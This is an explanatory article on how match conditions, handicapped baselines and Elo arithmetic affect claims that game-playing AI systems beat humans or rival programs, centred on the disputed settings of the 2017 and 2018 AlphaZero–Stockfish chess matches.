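# How match conditions and weakened opponents shape claims that AI has beaten people or rival programs

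## What it means for an AI to beat a baseline

Researchers have used games to measure artificial intelligence since the field began. A game has fixed rules and a clear result, so a match against a strong opponent looks like a ready-made test of a program. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon lost a 40-game series to a former world champion by one point. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. Developers have since announced victories over professionals in poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In the board game Stratego, the program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer 15 games to one, with four draws, as Slashdot reported in *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

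The baseline is the opponent, whether a person, team or program, that developers compare an AI system with. The match conditions are everything the organisers fix before play, including the rules, thinking time, hardware, interface, number of games and choice of opponent. Announcements tend to give the result without the conditions, as in "AI beats humans at poker". An experiment can show only that one version of one program outscored particular opponents under particular conditions, and most arguments about famous AI victories concern the gap between that finding and the broader claim.

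Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, reported that their program AlphaZero had "convincingly defeated a world-champion program in each case", referring to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. The chess result came from 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with a one-gigabyte hash table, the memory where it stores positions it has already examined. Both programs had one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

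Headlines can also drop conditions that favoured the human. In September 2026, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, had beaten the engine KataGo in July. According to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, Shin won two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour and five hours on his clock, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had to stop calculating during Shin's turns.

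At the first move of the deciding game, Shin's estimated chance of winning was 99 per cent. That estimate presumably assumes engine-quality play from both sides, since he had lost the opening game badly with the same handicap. Few observers had expected him to win more than once, so the result was a real achievement. But Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) acknowledges that people can no longer compete with the best engines on even terms. The organisers chose the handicap and the clock to make the chances roughly equal, so the match measured how much stronger KataGo is than Shin.

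### Three claims from one result

People use match results to support three different claims: that the AI won this match, that it is stronger at the game, and that it has a general ability that the game happens to reveal.

Anyone with the rules and the game logs can check whether the AI won the match, and critics seldom dispute the result.

Someone who calls an AI stronger at a game is predicting that it would keep winning if the organisers changed things that ought not to matter much, such as the day, the map, the opening position or the particular expert it plays. An AI can win a match and still leave that prediction in doubt. In August 2018, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five won a best-of-three at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five each control characters called heroes. OpenAI placed the opposing team in the 99.95th percentile of players. For the third game, the audience picked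 the program's heroes to make its task hard, and the human team won. Whether OpenAI Five was the stronger side at Dota 2 depends partly on whether one thinks that coping with an awkward set of heroes is part of the game.

Claims of general ability go furthest beyond the evidence. When the poker program Libratus beat four professionals in January 2017, its co-developer Tuomas Sandholm said that the best AI's strategic reasoning with imperfect information "has now surpassed that of the best humans". In the same announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, the computer science head Frank Pfenning named business negotiation, military strategy, cybersecurity and medical treatment planning as fields that could benefit, and looked forward to a smartphone that negotiates the price of a car. Pfenning was talking about systems built like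 Libratus, and his hope for the method is reasonable, but the poker match did not test it.

The word "general" in the title of the AlphaZero paper needs the same care. It applies to the algorithm, which used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but not to the resulting players. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy could not play Go.

Readers easily move from a claim about how well an AI performed to a broader claim about what it can do. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) takes its explanation from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who holds that people infer competence from performance. The world's best human Go player could surely manage on a board of another size, lose on purpose, or get by at chess. For most of the game programs reviewed in the paper, similar inferences did not hold.

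A test of general ability would have to differ from a match with a champion. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes drawing representative samples from all the games that people design for one another, and comparing how well a machine and a typical human player learn them with the same amount of play. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, Julian Togelius, who co-wrote *Leveling the Playing Field*, has proposed a similar test with other colleagues, in which a system would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no prior training on them, in about the time a person would need. Both proposals measure the ability to learn many games, and winning one game after very long practice is almost no evidence of that ability.

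### Programs and people as opponents

A rival program is easier to study as a baseline than a human player. Anyone can record its settings, it does not tire, and a critic can change the settings and rerun the match years later. But adjustable settings also make a program easy to weaken. An experimenter can give it too little memory or slow hardware, remove its opening book (a prepared list of good early moves it can play without calculating), or impose time odds, which give one side less thinking time than the other. Any of these may produce a handicapped baseline, one whose conditions keep it below its normal strength. This can happen unintentionally, through default settings or a time limit that suits one program's design better than the other's.

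Human opponents present other difficulties. Researchers can't copy a champion or restore one to an earlier level of form, so matches are short. OpenAI Five beat the world champion team, OG, in only two games. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar played five test games against each of two professionals. People also tire, learn during the match, and must use their eyes and hands to play.

The choice of human opponent matters as much as an engine's settings. StarCraft players choose one of three "races", each with its own units, and most professionals specialise in one. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, the first of AlphaStar's two opponents, was a top professional with the Zerg race but played his games against it as Protoss. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) rated him a Grandmaster-level player with Protoss, though not a top professional.

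Reports on human baselines often leave out such details, in games and elsewhere. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that answer questions about images, and 49 of them included a human baseline. Of those 49, one gave the resolution of the test takers' screens and one stated a time limit. Without a stated time limit, readers cannot tell whether the human score came from careful work or a quick glance.

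### The Elo difference

To say how much stronger one side was, researchers usually convert the score into an Elo difference, a gap in playing strength that they calculate from the share of points scored. The scale takes its name from Arpad Elo, the chess master who devised it. A win counts one point and a draw half a point. If *s* is the share of the available points that a player scored, the difference *D* is

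*D* = 400 × log₁₀( *s* / (1 − *s*) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds, the ratio of points won to points lost, and every 400 Elo points of difference multiplies the odds by ten. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws gave it 28 + 36 = 64 points from 100 games. The odds are 0.64/0.36, or about 1.78, whose logarithm is 0.25, so the Elo difference is 400 × 0.25 = 100. A difference of 200 corresponds to about 76 per cent of the points. By the same calculation, Ataraxos, which took 17 points out of 20 against Niemeijer, was about 300 Elo points ahead. A clean sweep has no finite Elo difference because the formula divides by zero. AlphaStar's two 5–0 results therefore set no upper limit on its advantage, and because each match had only five games, the lower limit is uncertain too.

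A record of 64 wins and 36 losses would also give AlphaZero a gap of 100 Elo points, but the contest would have been very different. Silver and colleagues remark that frequent draws in top-level chess compress the Elo scale, so a program can be almost unbeatable and still show a modest gap. Draws also make the estimate more precise. If the games are independent, the usual 95 per cent margin on the gap runs from about 70 to 135 points for AlphaZero's actual record, and from about 30 to 175 for 64 wins and 36 losses.

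An Elo difference also applies only to the conditions of the match, such as the version of Stockfish, the hardware and the time limit. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the gap between the two changed with the time limit. Ratings from separate pools of players are not comparable either, so a rating of 3,000 on one list may not indicate the same strength as 3,000 on another.

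### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues, whose paper is mainly about matches between machines and people, sorted the usual complaints about fairness into seven dimensions. They start from a common view in sport that a contest is unfair when one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. They admit that players of the same game often disagree about which circumstances those are.

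Input fairness concerns what each side perceives. In its first matches, AlphaStar read the properties of every visible unit on the map through a raw interface, which sends game data straight to the program without a screen, while its opponents had to move a camera. Output fairness concerns how each side acts. OpenAI Five could specify an ability, a target and an offset in one instruction, while a person needs key presses and an imprecise mouse movement. These problems mostly don't arise in board games. A human assistant placed AlphaGo's stones, and placing them itself would not have made it a better Go player.

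Experience fairness is about how much each side has played. OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 against itself over ten months. Knowledge fairness is about how much each side can use what others worked out in advance. Deep Blue used a database of opening moves and endgames during its games with Kasparov, which tournament rules forbid human players to do.

Compute fairness means giving both sides equal processing power, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Canaan and colleagues consider energy, number of neurons, positions examined and money, and find problems with each. In the 2017 chess match, Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80 thousand, so by that measure AlphaZero was at a disadvantage by a factor of almost 900. Comparing the cost of the hardware might not give the same result.

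Psychological fairness concerns fear, fatigue and nerves, which at the time of writing affected only people. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, thought psychology might be the weakest part of human beings. Canaan and colleagues saw people as well ahead in common-sense fairness. A newcomer to a video game already expects that coins are worth collecting and that a bomb will break a cracked wall.

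Contests between people control for some of these dimensions but not others. Sports bodies regulate physical advantages, with weight classes and bans on certain drugs, and treat nearly everything else as skill. Spectators praise a grandmaster who knows more openings or stays calmer under pressure, but may call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

Canaan and colleagues argue that organisers could not equalise all seven, whether they helped the person or limited the program. To help Kasparov against Deep Blue, they could give him the same tables, and spare boards for trying out moves to match its ability to search ahead. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers have argued that a tool someone relies on can count as part of that person's mind, and on this view there is no obvious point at which to stop adding tools. The human side would end up consulting a copy of the program and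 playing its moves.

Organisers could instead restrict the machine, forbidding first its tables, then its search, then whatever looks unfair next. But critics can describe any technique as mere instruction-following, as in John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, and by that standard no victory would ever count. Adding random errors in tense positions to imitate nerves would not help either, since it would defeat the purpose of building a strong player.

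Canaan and colleagues conclude that a system fair on all seven dimensions would in effect have to be a flesh-and-blood human with a human past. So no match between a person and a machine is completely fair, and success in any single game cannot establish human-level intelligence. They maintain that the results are still valuable.

### Four contests and their disputed conditions

The dimensions matter to different degrees in different games. In four of the best-known contests, critics have concentrated on different conditions.

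| Contest | Headline claim | Opponent | Most disputed condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess, 2017 | Silver and colleagues: "convincingly defeated a world-champion program" | Stockfish, the 2016 champion among chess engines | Stockfish's settings, especially its one-gigabyte hash table and the fixed minute per move |
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II, matches in December 2018 | DeepMind: "the first Artificial Intelligence to defeat a top professional player" | The professionals TLO and MaNa | The raw interface, and the speed and precision of AlphaStar's commands |
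| OpenAI Five, Dota 2, April 2019 | OpenAI: "the first AI to beat the world champions in an esports game" | OG, the world champion team | A hero pool (the set of characters open to the players) of only 17 |
| Libratus, poker, January 2017 | Carnegie Mellon University, quoting Sandholm: AI's strategic reasoning "has now surpassed that of the best humans" | Four professionals in two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em | Whether 120,000 hands were enough to separate skill from luck |

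## The opponent's settings: AlphaZero and Stockfish in 2017

DeepMind published the AlphaZero preprint on 5 December 2017. AlphaZero played 100 chess games against Stockfish, 50 as White and 50 as Black. It won 25 and drew 25 as White, and won three and drew 47 as Black. Silver and colleagues wrote that Stockfish played at its "strongest skill level" and that they chose the settings "to correspond with computer chess tournament conditions". The first statement probably means little, since Stockfish's Skill Level option weakens it for human opponents, and any serious test leaves that option at its maximum. Within days chess programmers were disputing that the settings matched tournament conditions.

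AlphaZero's opponent was the official Linux release of Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). Neither program could calculate during the other's turn. Silver and colleagues stated the number of threads, the hash size and the time limit, but not the processor. They listed an opening book and endgame tables among the usual parts of an engine like Stockfish, but did not say whether Stockfish had either in the match.

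### How an engine uses its settings

Stockfish chooses a move by searching ahead through its own moves and the opponent's replies, scoring the position at the end of each line, and picking the move that turns out best against the strongest replies. It cannot search every line more than a few moves deep, so it relies on a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. If it has already found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move lets the opponent win a rook, it can abandon the second move without checking the opponent's other replies. Pruning saves the most work when the engine examines the best moves first, so Stockfish searches to a shallow depth, then one step deeper, and so on, using each pass to help order the moves for the next.

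A hash table speeds up an engine's search. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and the engine does not have to search that position again if its earlier result is in the table. The table also holds the best move found so far, which the engine can try first on its next pass. Once the table is full, new entries overwrite old ones and the engine has to repeat some of its work.

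Threads are streams of calculation that run in parallel. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Lazy SMP* page, Stockfish adopted its present way of dividing work among them in January 2016. The threads search the same position almost independently and share their findings through the hash table, so memory also affects how well they work.

In most tournaments a player gets a fixed amount of time to divide among many moves, and Stockfish has rules for dividing it. It moves quickly when the choice is easy and takes longer when a deeper search casts doubt on the move it was about to play. An opening book saves time at the start of the game and keeps the engine out of lines known to be bad. Endgame tables give the perfect move in every position with six or fewer pieces.

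### One minute for every move

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to nearly all of these settings in a statement to Chess.com, printed in full in Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*. He thought the result was "not particularly meaningful" by itself and that more normal conditions would have produced many more draws. He also accepted that AlphaZero could have played better if DeepMind had put more work into it.

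Romstad first objected to the time limit, which gave both programs a fixed minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of effort into deciding when it should spend extra time, and he expected its strength to "suffer significantly" when it could not do so. The limit was also unusual. *Checkmate*, in The Register, cites the example of the World Chess Federation's allowance of 90 minutes for the first 40 moves and 30 minutes for the rest, with 30 seconds added per move.

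Programmers disagreed about how much this mattered, mostly on TalkChess and Open Chess, two forums for people who write and test engines. The difficult case is when Stockfish has settled on a move, searches one step deeper, and finds that the move is worse than it seemed. With a game clock it can take extra time to find a replacement, but with a fixed limit it may run out of time first. In *AlphaZero Chess test*, a forum user, Milos, argued that the engine then plays a move its search has already shown to be bad, which lowers its Elo considerably. Another user replied that the move would still be at least as good as the engine's earlier choice, since the deeper search could only replace it with something better.

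Adam Hair, an engine tester on the same forum, pointed out that Stockfish also limits its extra time under a normal clock, so the problem is not unique to fixed time. He believed the loss of strength was moderate at one second per move and smaller at one minute. But his figures were indirect, because he had measured how much a larger hash table helped under each kind of clock. The gain was 21 to 25 Elo with fixed time and 28 to 29 with a normal clock. None of these tests measured how much strength Stockfish lost from the fixed minute alone.

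### One gigabyte of memory

The hash table drew the most criticism, partly because anyone could do the arithmetic. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, and each entry in its table takes 10 bytes, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. If the engine stored every position it examined during one move, it would write

70,000,000 × 10 bytes × 60 seconds = 42,000,000,000 bytes,

or 42 GB, into a table of 1 GB. Vincent Lejeune, in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, listed the small table among Stockfish's handicaps, and in the discussion that followed the Stockfish developer Gary Linscott called the choice "a pretty serious error". He calculated that the engine was overwriting the whole table about once a second, and thought that it should have had 32 or 64 GB.

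Stockfish needed much less than 42 GB, however. H. G. Muller, a chess programmer who defended the match on both forums, pointed out that if all those positions were different, a hash table of any size would be useless, because the engine would never meet a stored position again. In a real search many positions are repeats, and most of the rest never recur, so losing them does no harm. In his own tests, engines played worse only when the table was smaller than about a tenth of the simple estimate. By that rule Stockfish needed about 4 GB, four times what it had. Muller put the loss at 5 to 8 Elo per doubling, or 10 to 16 Elo in all.

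Muller's opponents doubted that Stockfish needed so little memory for its hash table. In *Alpha Zero*, BB+ applied Muller's rate to the six doublings from 1 GB to 64 GB and estimated a gain of 30 to 45 Elo, a third to a half of AlphaZero's margin. In the same discussion, Mark Lefler, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, estimated about 50. He noted that Stockfish's table fills quickly because it stores even the positions from the short capture sequences at the end of each line, and that Stockfish's threads depend on the table to share results.

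Experiments gave some support to both sides. In *AlphaZero Chess test*, fastgm came closest to the match conditions. He played Stockfish 8 with 16 GB of memory against Stockfish 8 with 512 MB, each on 31 threads with exactly 60 seconds per move. The version with more memory won three games, lost one and drew 96, a difference of about 7 Elo. With so few decisive games, the uncertainty ranged from about 5 Elo in favour of less memory to 23 in favour of more. A reader of *AlphaZero Chess test* objected that 512 MB on fastgm's older processors handicapped Stockfish less than 1 GB on a modern machine, and suggested 256 MB instead.

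Kai Laskos, in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, found a much larger effect. He ran Stockfish on a single thread at three seconds per move and gave one copy a hash table that it overfilled about 50 times, close to the 42 times in the simple estimate for the match. After 312 games, that copy was 44 Elo behind a copy with ample memory, more than he had expected. The Stockfish project later published similar measurements in *Useful data*. Version 15.1 lost 48 Elo in one-minute games when its table was 90 per cent full on average, and up to 95 Elo in four-minute games when the table was fuller still. However, those games were short and began from lopsided openings, which produce fewer draws and so widen Elo gaps.

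The fastgm test deserves the most weight because it used many threads and the full minute per move, and at that speed two copies of Stockfish drew almost every game. Too little memory alone is unlikely to have turned an even match into one with 28 wins and no losses. DeepMind still gave Stockfish too little memory. The Stockfish project now recommends 64 MB per thread, or 4 GB for 64 threads, for a game with about one minute on the clock, whereas Stockfish had a minute for each move in the AlphaZero match.

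### Untested threads and an older version

Romstad also said that Stockfish had run on "far more search threads" than anyone had tested to a significant extent. ChessBase (2017), the chess software company and news site, took him to mean that the parallel hardware helped the engine only to a limited extent. Later measurements in *Useful data* suggest that it helped considerably. In very short games, Stockfish with 64 threads had to examine about twice as many positions as it did with one thread to play equally well, so 64 threads were equivalent to about 32 perfectly efficient ones. Efficiency improved with longer thinking time. These results come from later versions of the engine, and the small hash table may have made the threads less efficient in 2017, but the thread count was probably not a serious handicap.

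Stockfish 8 was about a year old. Volunteers improve the engine continually, and Lefler estimated that it had gained about 40 Elo since that release. This fits the results in *Useful data*, where Stockfish 9, released soon after the match, finished 40 to 50 Elo ahead of version 8 in very fast games. Muller replied that DeepMind had used the latest official release, which had won TCEC, and that testing against an unfinished version would not have looked good.

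The 40 Elo may also overstate what a newer Stockfish would have gained against AlphaZero. Matthew Lai, a co-author of the preprint, wrote on TalkChess in a personal capacity (matthewlai, 2018) that the gap between two versions of one program is always larger than the newer version's improvement against other opponents. Two versions of Stockfish play in much the same way, so the newer one can exploit the weaknesses its developers have just fixed.

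### No opening book

Grandmasters cared more about the openings. Klein reported in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish needs an opening book to play at its best. Nakamura thought a book would have changed the margin but not the winner. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who advised the Komodo team, argued that AlphaZero had in effect built its own book while training, so a top engine with a good book would have been a fairer opponent.

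Muller disagreed with the comparison. AlphaZero had no stored list of moves either. It used general chess principles it had learned to find its opening moves during the game, as any engine may try to do. But AlphaZero's training began from the starting position tens of millions of times, while the Stockfish developers had less reason to tune their engine for the first few moves, since a book normally covers them. The missing book therefore probably hurt Stockfish more than AlphaZero. Lejeune cited a gain of 45 Elo in fast games from the strongest free book then available. Endgame tables add less. In *Useful data*, the six-piece tables added about 16 Elo to Stockfish 8 in games of ten seconds a side.

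In a separate experiment, Silver and colleagues started a 100-game match from each of the 12 openings that people play most often, and AlphaZero won all 12 matches. ChessBase noted that it could still be beaten in these openings. With Black in one line of the Sicilian Defence, AlphaZero won three games, lost seven and drew 40. BB+ would have preferred openings from an independent collection, because AlphaZero had practised these 12 in training.

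### What the settings cost together

Even if each of these handicaps was modest, their combined effect might have been large. Lefler estimated that Stockfish lost 40 Elo from the older version and 50 from the small hash table, and thought that these losses and the missing opening book could explain AlphaZero's whole 100-point lead. Lejeune estimated that a larger hash table, a normal clock, an opening book and a current version would together have made Stockfish about 100 Elo stronger.

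In January 2018, Hair tried to measure the combined effect of these settings in *Stockfish Handicap Test*. He played 100 games between two copies of a close relative of Stockfish on one core of an old computer. One copy had a fixed minute per move, 32 MB of hash memory, no opening book and no endgame tables. The other had 40 minutes for every 40 moves, 2 GB of hash memory, a strong opening book and five-piece endgame tables. His processor ran at about one sixty-fourth of the speed DeepMind reported, so the weaker copy had about twice as much memory relative to its speed as Stockfish had in the match. The full-strength copy won 23 games, drew 77 and lost none, a lead of about 85 Elo, plus or minus 31.

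That is very close to AlphaZero's result, but one forum user went too far in concluding that a full-strength Stockfish was "totally on par" with AlphaZero. Both players in Hair's test were the same engine, so Lai's point about related programs applies. AlphaZero might also have gained from a book and a flexible clock, which Hair gave only to Stockfish.

All 50 of Hair's games in which the full-strength copy had White reached the same opening, the Two Knights Defence, and 21 of the 23 wins came from those games. Many of the games therefore resembled one another, so the real uncertainty was greater than the stated margin. The opening book also played about 15 moves a game instantly, which left the full-strength copy an average of 80 seconds for each remaining move, against 59 for its opponent. Hair's result is good evidence that the match settings weakened Stockfish noticeably, but it can't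 show how Stockfish would have scored against AlphaZero without them.

Muller thought the exact margin didn't matter. DeepMind wanted to show that a program could teach itself to play at Stockfish's level, and a program that loses none of 100 games has done so, whether it is 90 or 100 Elo better. BB+ agreed that this was the main scientific interest, but argued that anyone who presents the defeat of Stockfish as the main result should be strict about the conditions, particularly the opponent's. The match was much stronger evidence that AlphaZero had reached the top level of computer chess than that it was 100 Elo better than the best available Stockfish. The broader claim that AlphaZero was stronger did hold up, since it won by a similar margin when DeepMind repeated the match in 2018 under more normal conditions.

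### How the press told it

Little of this appeared in the first reports. Klein wrote on Chess.com that AlphaZero had "obliterated" Stockfish, which "didn't stand a chance". In *The future is here*, on ChessBase, Albert Silver (2017; not the David Silver of the preprint) wrote that AlphaZero had beaten the "latest and greatest version of Stockfish" and that Stockfish's computer was "running nearly 900 times faster". That was the ratio of positions examined per second, which doesn't measure the computers' speed because AlphaZero does far more calculation on each position.

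A week later ChessBase published a more sceptical article, which called the press reaction "markedly uncritical", the comparison with Stockfish "misleading" and the time control "totally unusual, even nonsense". The Register called the games "seemingly rigged", but the known facts don't support that accusation. Silver and colleagues had published the hash size and time limit that critics objected to, and they had given the same 1 GB of hash to Elmo, the shogi engine. BB+ suspected that they had simply wanted matching numbers.

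DeepMind made the match hard to check. It told The Register that it could not comment during peer review, and published only ten of the 100 games, all of them AlphaZero wins. *Stockfish in a Straitjacket?* (2018), a post on the blog Chess for All Ages, reported that the other 90 were still unpublished three months later. The post quoted Nelson Hernandez, a TCEC insider, who compared the event to a boxing match in which one fighter had nobody in his corner and his opponent had picked the referee and judges.

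ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) later gave the preprint's hash size as 32 MB instead of 1 GB. The wrong figure may have come from Hair's scaled-down test, which used 32 MB.

### Questions to ask about the opponent

Readers of similar claims should first check the opponent's exact version and date. Here, "world-champion program" referred to Stockfish as the 2016 TCEC champion, and another engine, Houdini, won the next TCEC title at about the time the preprint appeared.

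Readers should compare the opponent's processor, threads, memory, clock, opening book and endgame tables with what the engine's developers recommend and what it uses in serious tournaments. If a report omits a setting, as DeepMind's omitted the opening book, readers shouldn't assume that the opponent had the usual setting. Some settings are easy to check on an ordinary computer. For example, Stockfish displays how full its hash table is, and its developers advise keeping the average below 30 per cent.

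It also matters who chose the settings and whether the opponent's developers agreed to them. DeepMind chose Stockfish's settings, and one contributor to the engine said DeepMind had not contacted the team beforehand. The two teams could have quickly agreed on the hash size and time control before the first game.

When nobody asked the developers how to configure the opponent, outsiders can still estimate the handicap by playing the program against itself, with the match settings on one side and the recommended settings on the other. The test needs several hundred games from varied openings, and a separate run for each setting shows which ones weakened the program.

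## Hardware and opening books: the 2018 AlphaZero matches

DeepMind answered most of the complaints about the 2017 settings by replaying the match in early 2018. It published the results in *Science* that December, a year after the preprint. An updated AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, winning 155, losing six and drawing 839, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *AlphaZero* (2018), DeepMind's summary of the paper.

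Each side had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could again choose when to spend extra time on a position. AlphaZero managed its clock more crudely. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *AlphaZero* page, it spent one twentieth of its remaining time on every move, which comes to nine minutes on the first. DeepMind copied most of the other settings from the 2016 TCEC final. According to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018), Stockfish had endgame tables, 44 threads on 44 processor cores, and 32 GB of hash memory, 32 times the 2017 amount. AlphaZero's machine had 44 cores and four tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

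Matthew Lai also explained the one-gigabyte hash table used in 2017 in *Alphazero news* (2018), a TalkChess thread. The team had chosen 1 GB early on, when it was running many games at once on one machine, and nobody changed the setting before the match. Lai wrote that he was the only member who knew conventional chess engines, "so it was my fault". The team noticed the setting while writing the preprint, disclosed it, and corrected it for the final paper.

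### Why the gap halved

AlphaZero scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, or 57.45 per cent. The odds are 0.5745/0.4255, or about 1.35, whose logarithm is 0.13, so the Elo difference is 52, against 100 in 2017. With this many games the 95 per cent margin runs only from about 44 to 60. (ChessBase reported a gap of 104 Elo, twice the correct figure.)

The bad settings in 2017 probably explain some of the 48 Elo drop in AlphaZero's lead, but the clock changed too. In a game of 80 moves a side, three hours plus 15 seconds per move averages two and a half minutes a move, compared with one minute before. Two strong programs make fewer mistakes when they have more time, and more of their games end in draws. The share of draws rose from 72 to 84 per cent, and Tord Romstad had expected such a rise under more normal conditions.

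More draws shrink the Elo gap between two players, even if the same side keeps winning nearly all the decisive games. AlphaZero won all 28 decisive games in 2017 and 155 of the 161 in 2018. If it had kept its 2018 ratio of wins to losses but drawn only 72 per cent of the games, it would have scored about 63 per cent, a gap of about 92 Elo. The extra draws therefore account for most of the fall in the Elo gap.

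Nobody has separated the causes of those draws. The better settings presumably helped Stockfish save some positions that it would have lost in 2017, and the slower pace would have produced more draws even without them. DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero and given Stockfish fewer threads. In the 2017 tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, so the longer clock may have helped AlphaZero while making its lead look smaller.

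### The extra matches

DeepMind expected further objections and ran several more matches. Chess for All Ages quoted the rules from the paper's supplement in *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (2019). Most matches had 1,000 games, but the programs played 400 games from each common human opening and 100 from each of 50 openings in the 2016 TCEC final.

DeepMind showed most of the scores as bars on a chart, without numbers. The percentages below are estimates by a forum user, Thomas A. Anderson, in *Alphazero news*.

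| Match | Games | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, normal starting position | 1,000 | 57.45 per cent |
| Newer Stockfish, the development version of 13 January 2018 | 1,000 | Nearly the same as against Stockfish 8 |
| Stockfish 8 with the Brainfish opening book | 1,000 | Won, with a similar overall score |
| 12 common human openings | 4,800 | About 59.5 per cent |
| 50 openings from the 2016 TCEC final | 5,000 | About 57 per cent |
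| AlphaZero with one tenth of Stockfish's time | 1,000 | Won |
| AlphaZero with one thirtieth of Stockfish's time | 1,000 | Lost |

The newer Stockfish, close to version 9, did hardly any better than version 8 against AlphaZero. This fits Lai's earlier warning about gains measured between two versions of one program, although the slower games would also have reduced the difference.

Brainfish is a variant of Stockfish with a large library of opening moves. DeepMind used it only for the book moves, then switched to Stockfish 8 for the rest of the game. Anderson estimates that Stockfish without a book won about 1 per cent of its games with White, drew 95 per cent and lost 4 per cent. With the book, it won 9 per cent, drew 73 per cent and lost 18 per cent, so its score with White fell from 48.5 to 45.5 per cent. The book improved its results with Black, and the two effects roughly cancelled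 out.

Lai guessed that the book often led Stockfish into the same poor line. Stefan Pohl, who runs a site that tests Brainfish, confirmed in *Alphazero news* that by default Brainfish always plays the same move in the same position. DeepMind did not know about an option for more varied play. To avoid a thousand near-copies of one game, DeepMind added a little randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves. This led to some extra losses, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, but Lai said it also led to more wins.

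In the matches at time odds, Stockfish kept its full three hours while DeepMind reduced AlphaZero's time. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when, as McGourty noted in *AlphaZero really is that good* (2018), it was examining about 10,000 times fewer positions. The two programs would have scored equally with AlphaZero at somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of Stockfish's time.

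A break-even point, the time handicap at which each side scores 50 per cent, has an advantage over an Elo difference as a measure of strength. Draws pull every score towards 50 per cent, but they don't move the break-even point. That point still depends on the match conditions. A tenth of three hours is 18 minutes, which is plenty for a chess program, and each further doubling of thinking time usually adds less strength than the one before. At a faster pace, AlphaZero would probably have broken even with a smaller handicap.

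### Where a game should start

The liveliest argument in 2018 was about openings. Lai considered the normal starting position "more scientifically pure", arguing that if organisers impose the first moves, they create a slightly different game from chess, with the opening as part of the rules. DeepMind included the TCEC openings to show that AlphaZero could also handle positions it would not normally choose.

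Kai Laskos, who had tested Stockfish's hash table after the 2017 match, thought that a thousand games from one position could provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of varied games. He gave the example of two programs that never vary their play, one of which wins with White and draws with Black. It scores 1.5 points in two games and 1,500 in 2,000. The longer match looks like much stronger evidence but adds no information. He also thought AlphaZero benefited because these games stayed close to the lines it had practised most.

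Lai replied that the programs did vary. Their threads never run with quite the same timing, and several early moves are about equally good, so the games were reasonably diverse, though he admitted there wasn't a lot of diversity. Anderson pointed out that AlphaZero scored between 57 and 60 per cent whether games began from the starting position, the human openings or the TCEC openings. That is good evidence that the main result did not come from a few repeated games.

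Laskos was not persuaded, because he distrusted the human openings as well. DeepMind had chosen the 12 that players had each used more than 100,000 times in an online database. Laskos reported that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method, did almost 100 Elo better from these openings than from a varied selection. He agreed with another user that most of them lead to closed positions with few tactics. Lai answered that DeepMind had simply used the most popular openings, and that if they favoured AlphaZero, AlphaZero was better at common human openings.

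Laskos considered the games from the TCEC openings the only reliable test. DeepMind released 100 of them, in which AlphaZero won 17, lost eight and drew 75, a lead of about 31 Elo. Stockfish 8 had beaten another engine, Houdini 5, by the same score in the 2016 final, and rating lists put Stockfish only 30 to 40 Elo ahead. Laskos inferred that Stockfish 10, then the newest version, would be about level with AlphaZero from these openings, and he was willing to bet on Stockfish at even odds.

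A hundred games are too few to support that inference. The 95 per cent interval for AlphaZero's lead in those games runs from about zero to 65 Elo. The full set of 5,000 games is better evidence. AlphaZero scored 57 per cent of the points in it, a lead of about 49 Elo, which is close to the main result. Laskos may still have been right about version 10, which DeepMind did not test.

Lai objected to the TCEC openings because many of them leave one side clearly better. If White's advantage were large enough, White would win nearly every game whoever was playing, and two programs of very different strength would finish level. Laskos replied that the same openings had separated Stockfish from Houdini well enough. Lai also thought that the TCEC openings were open and tactical, which suits Stockfish. AlphaZero had trouble with Black in them, and Lai said that it often loses to brilliant tactics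 that it misses because it examines too few positions.

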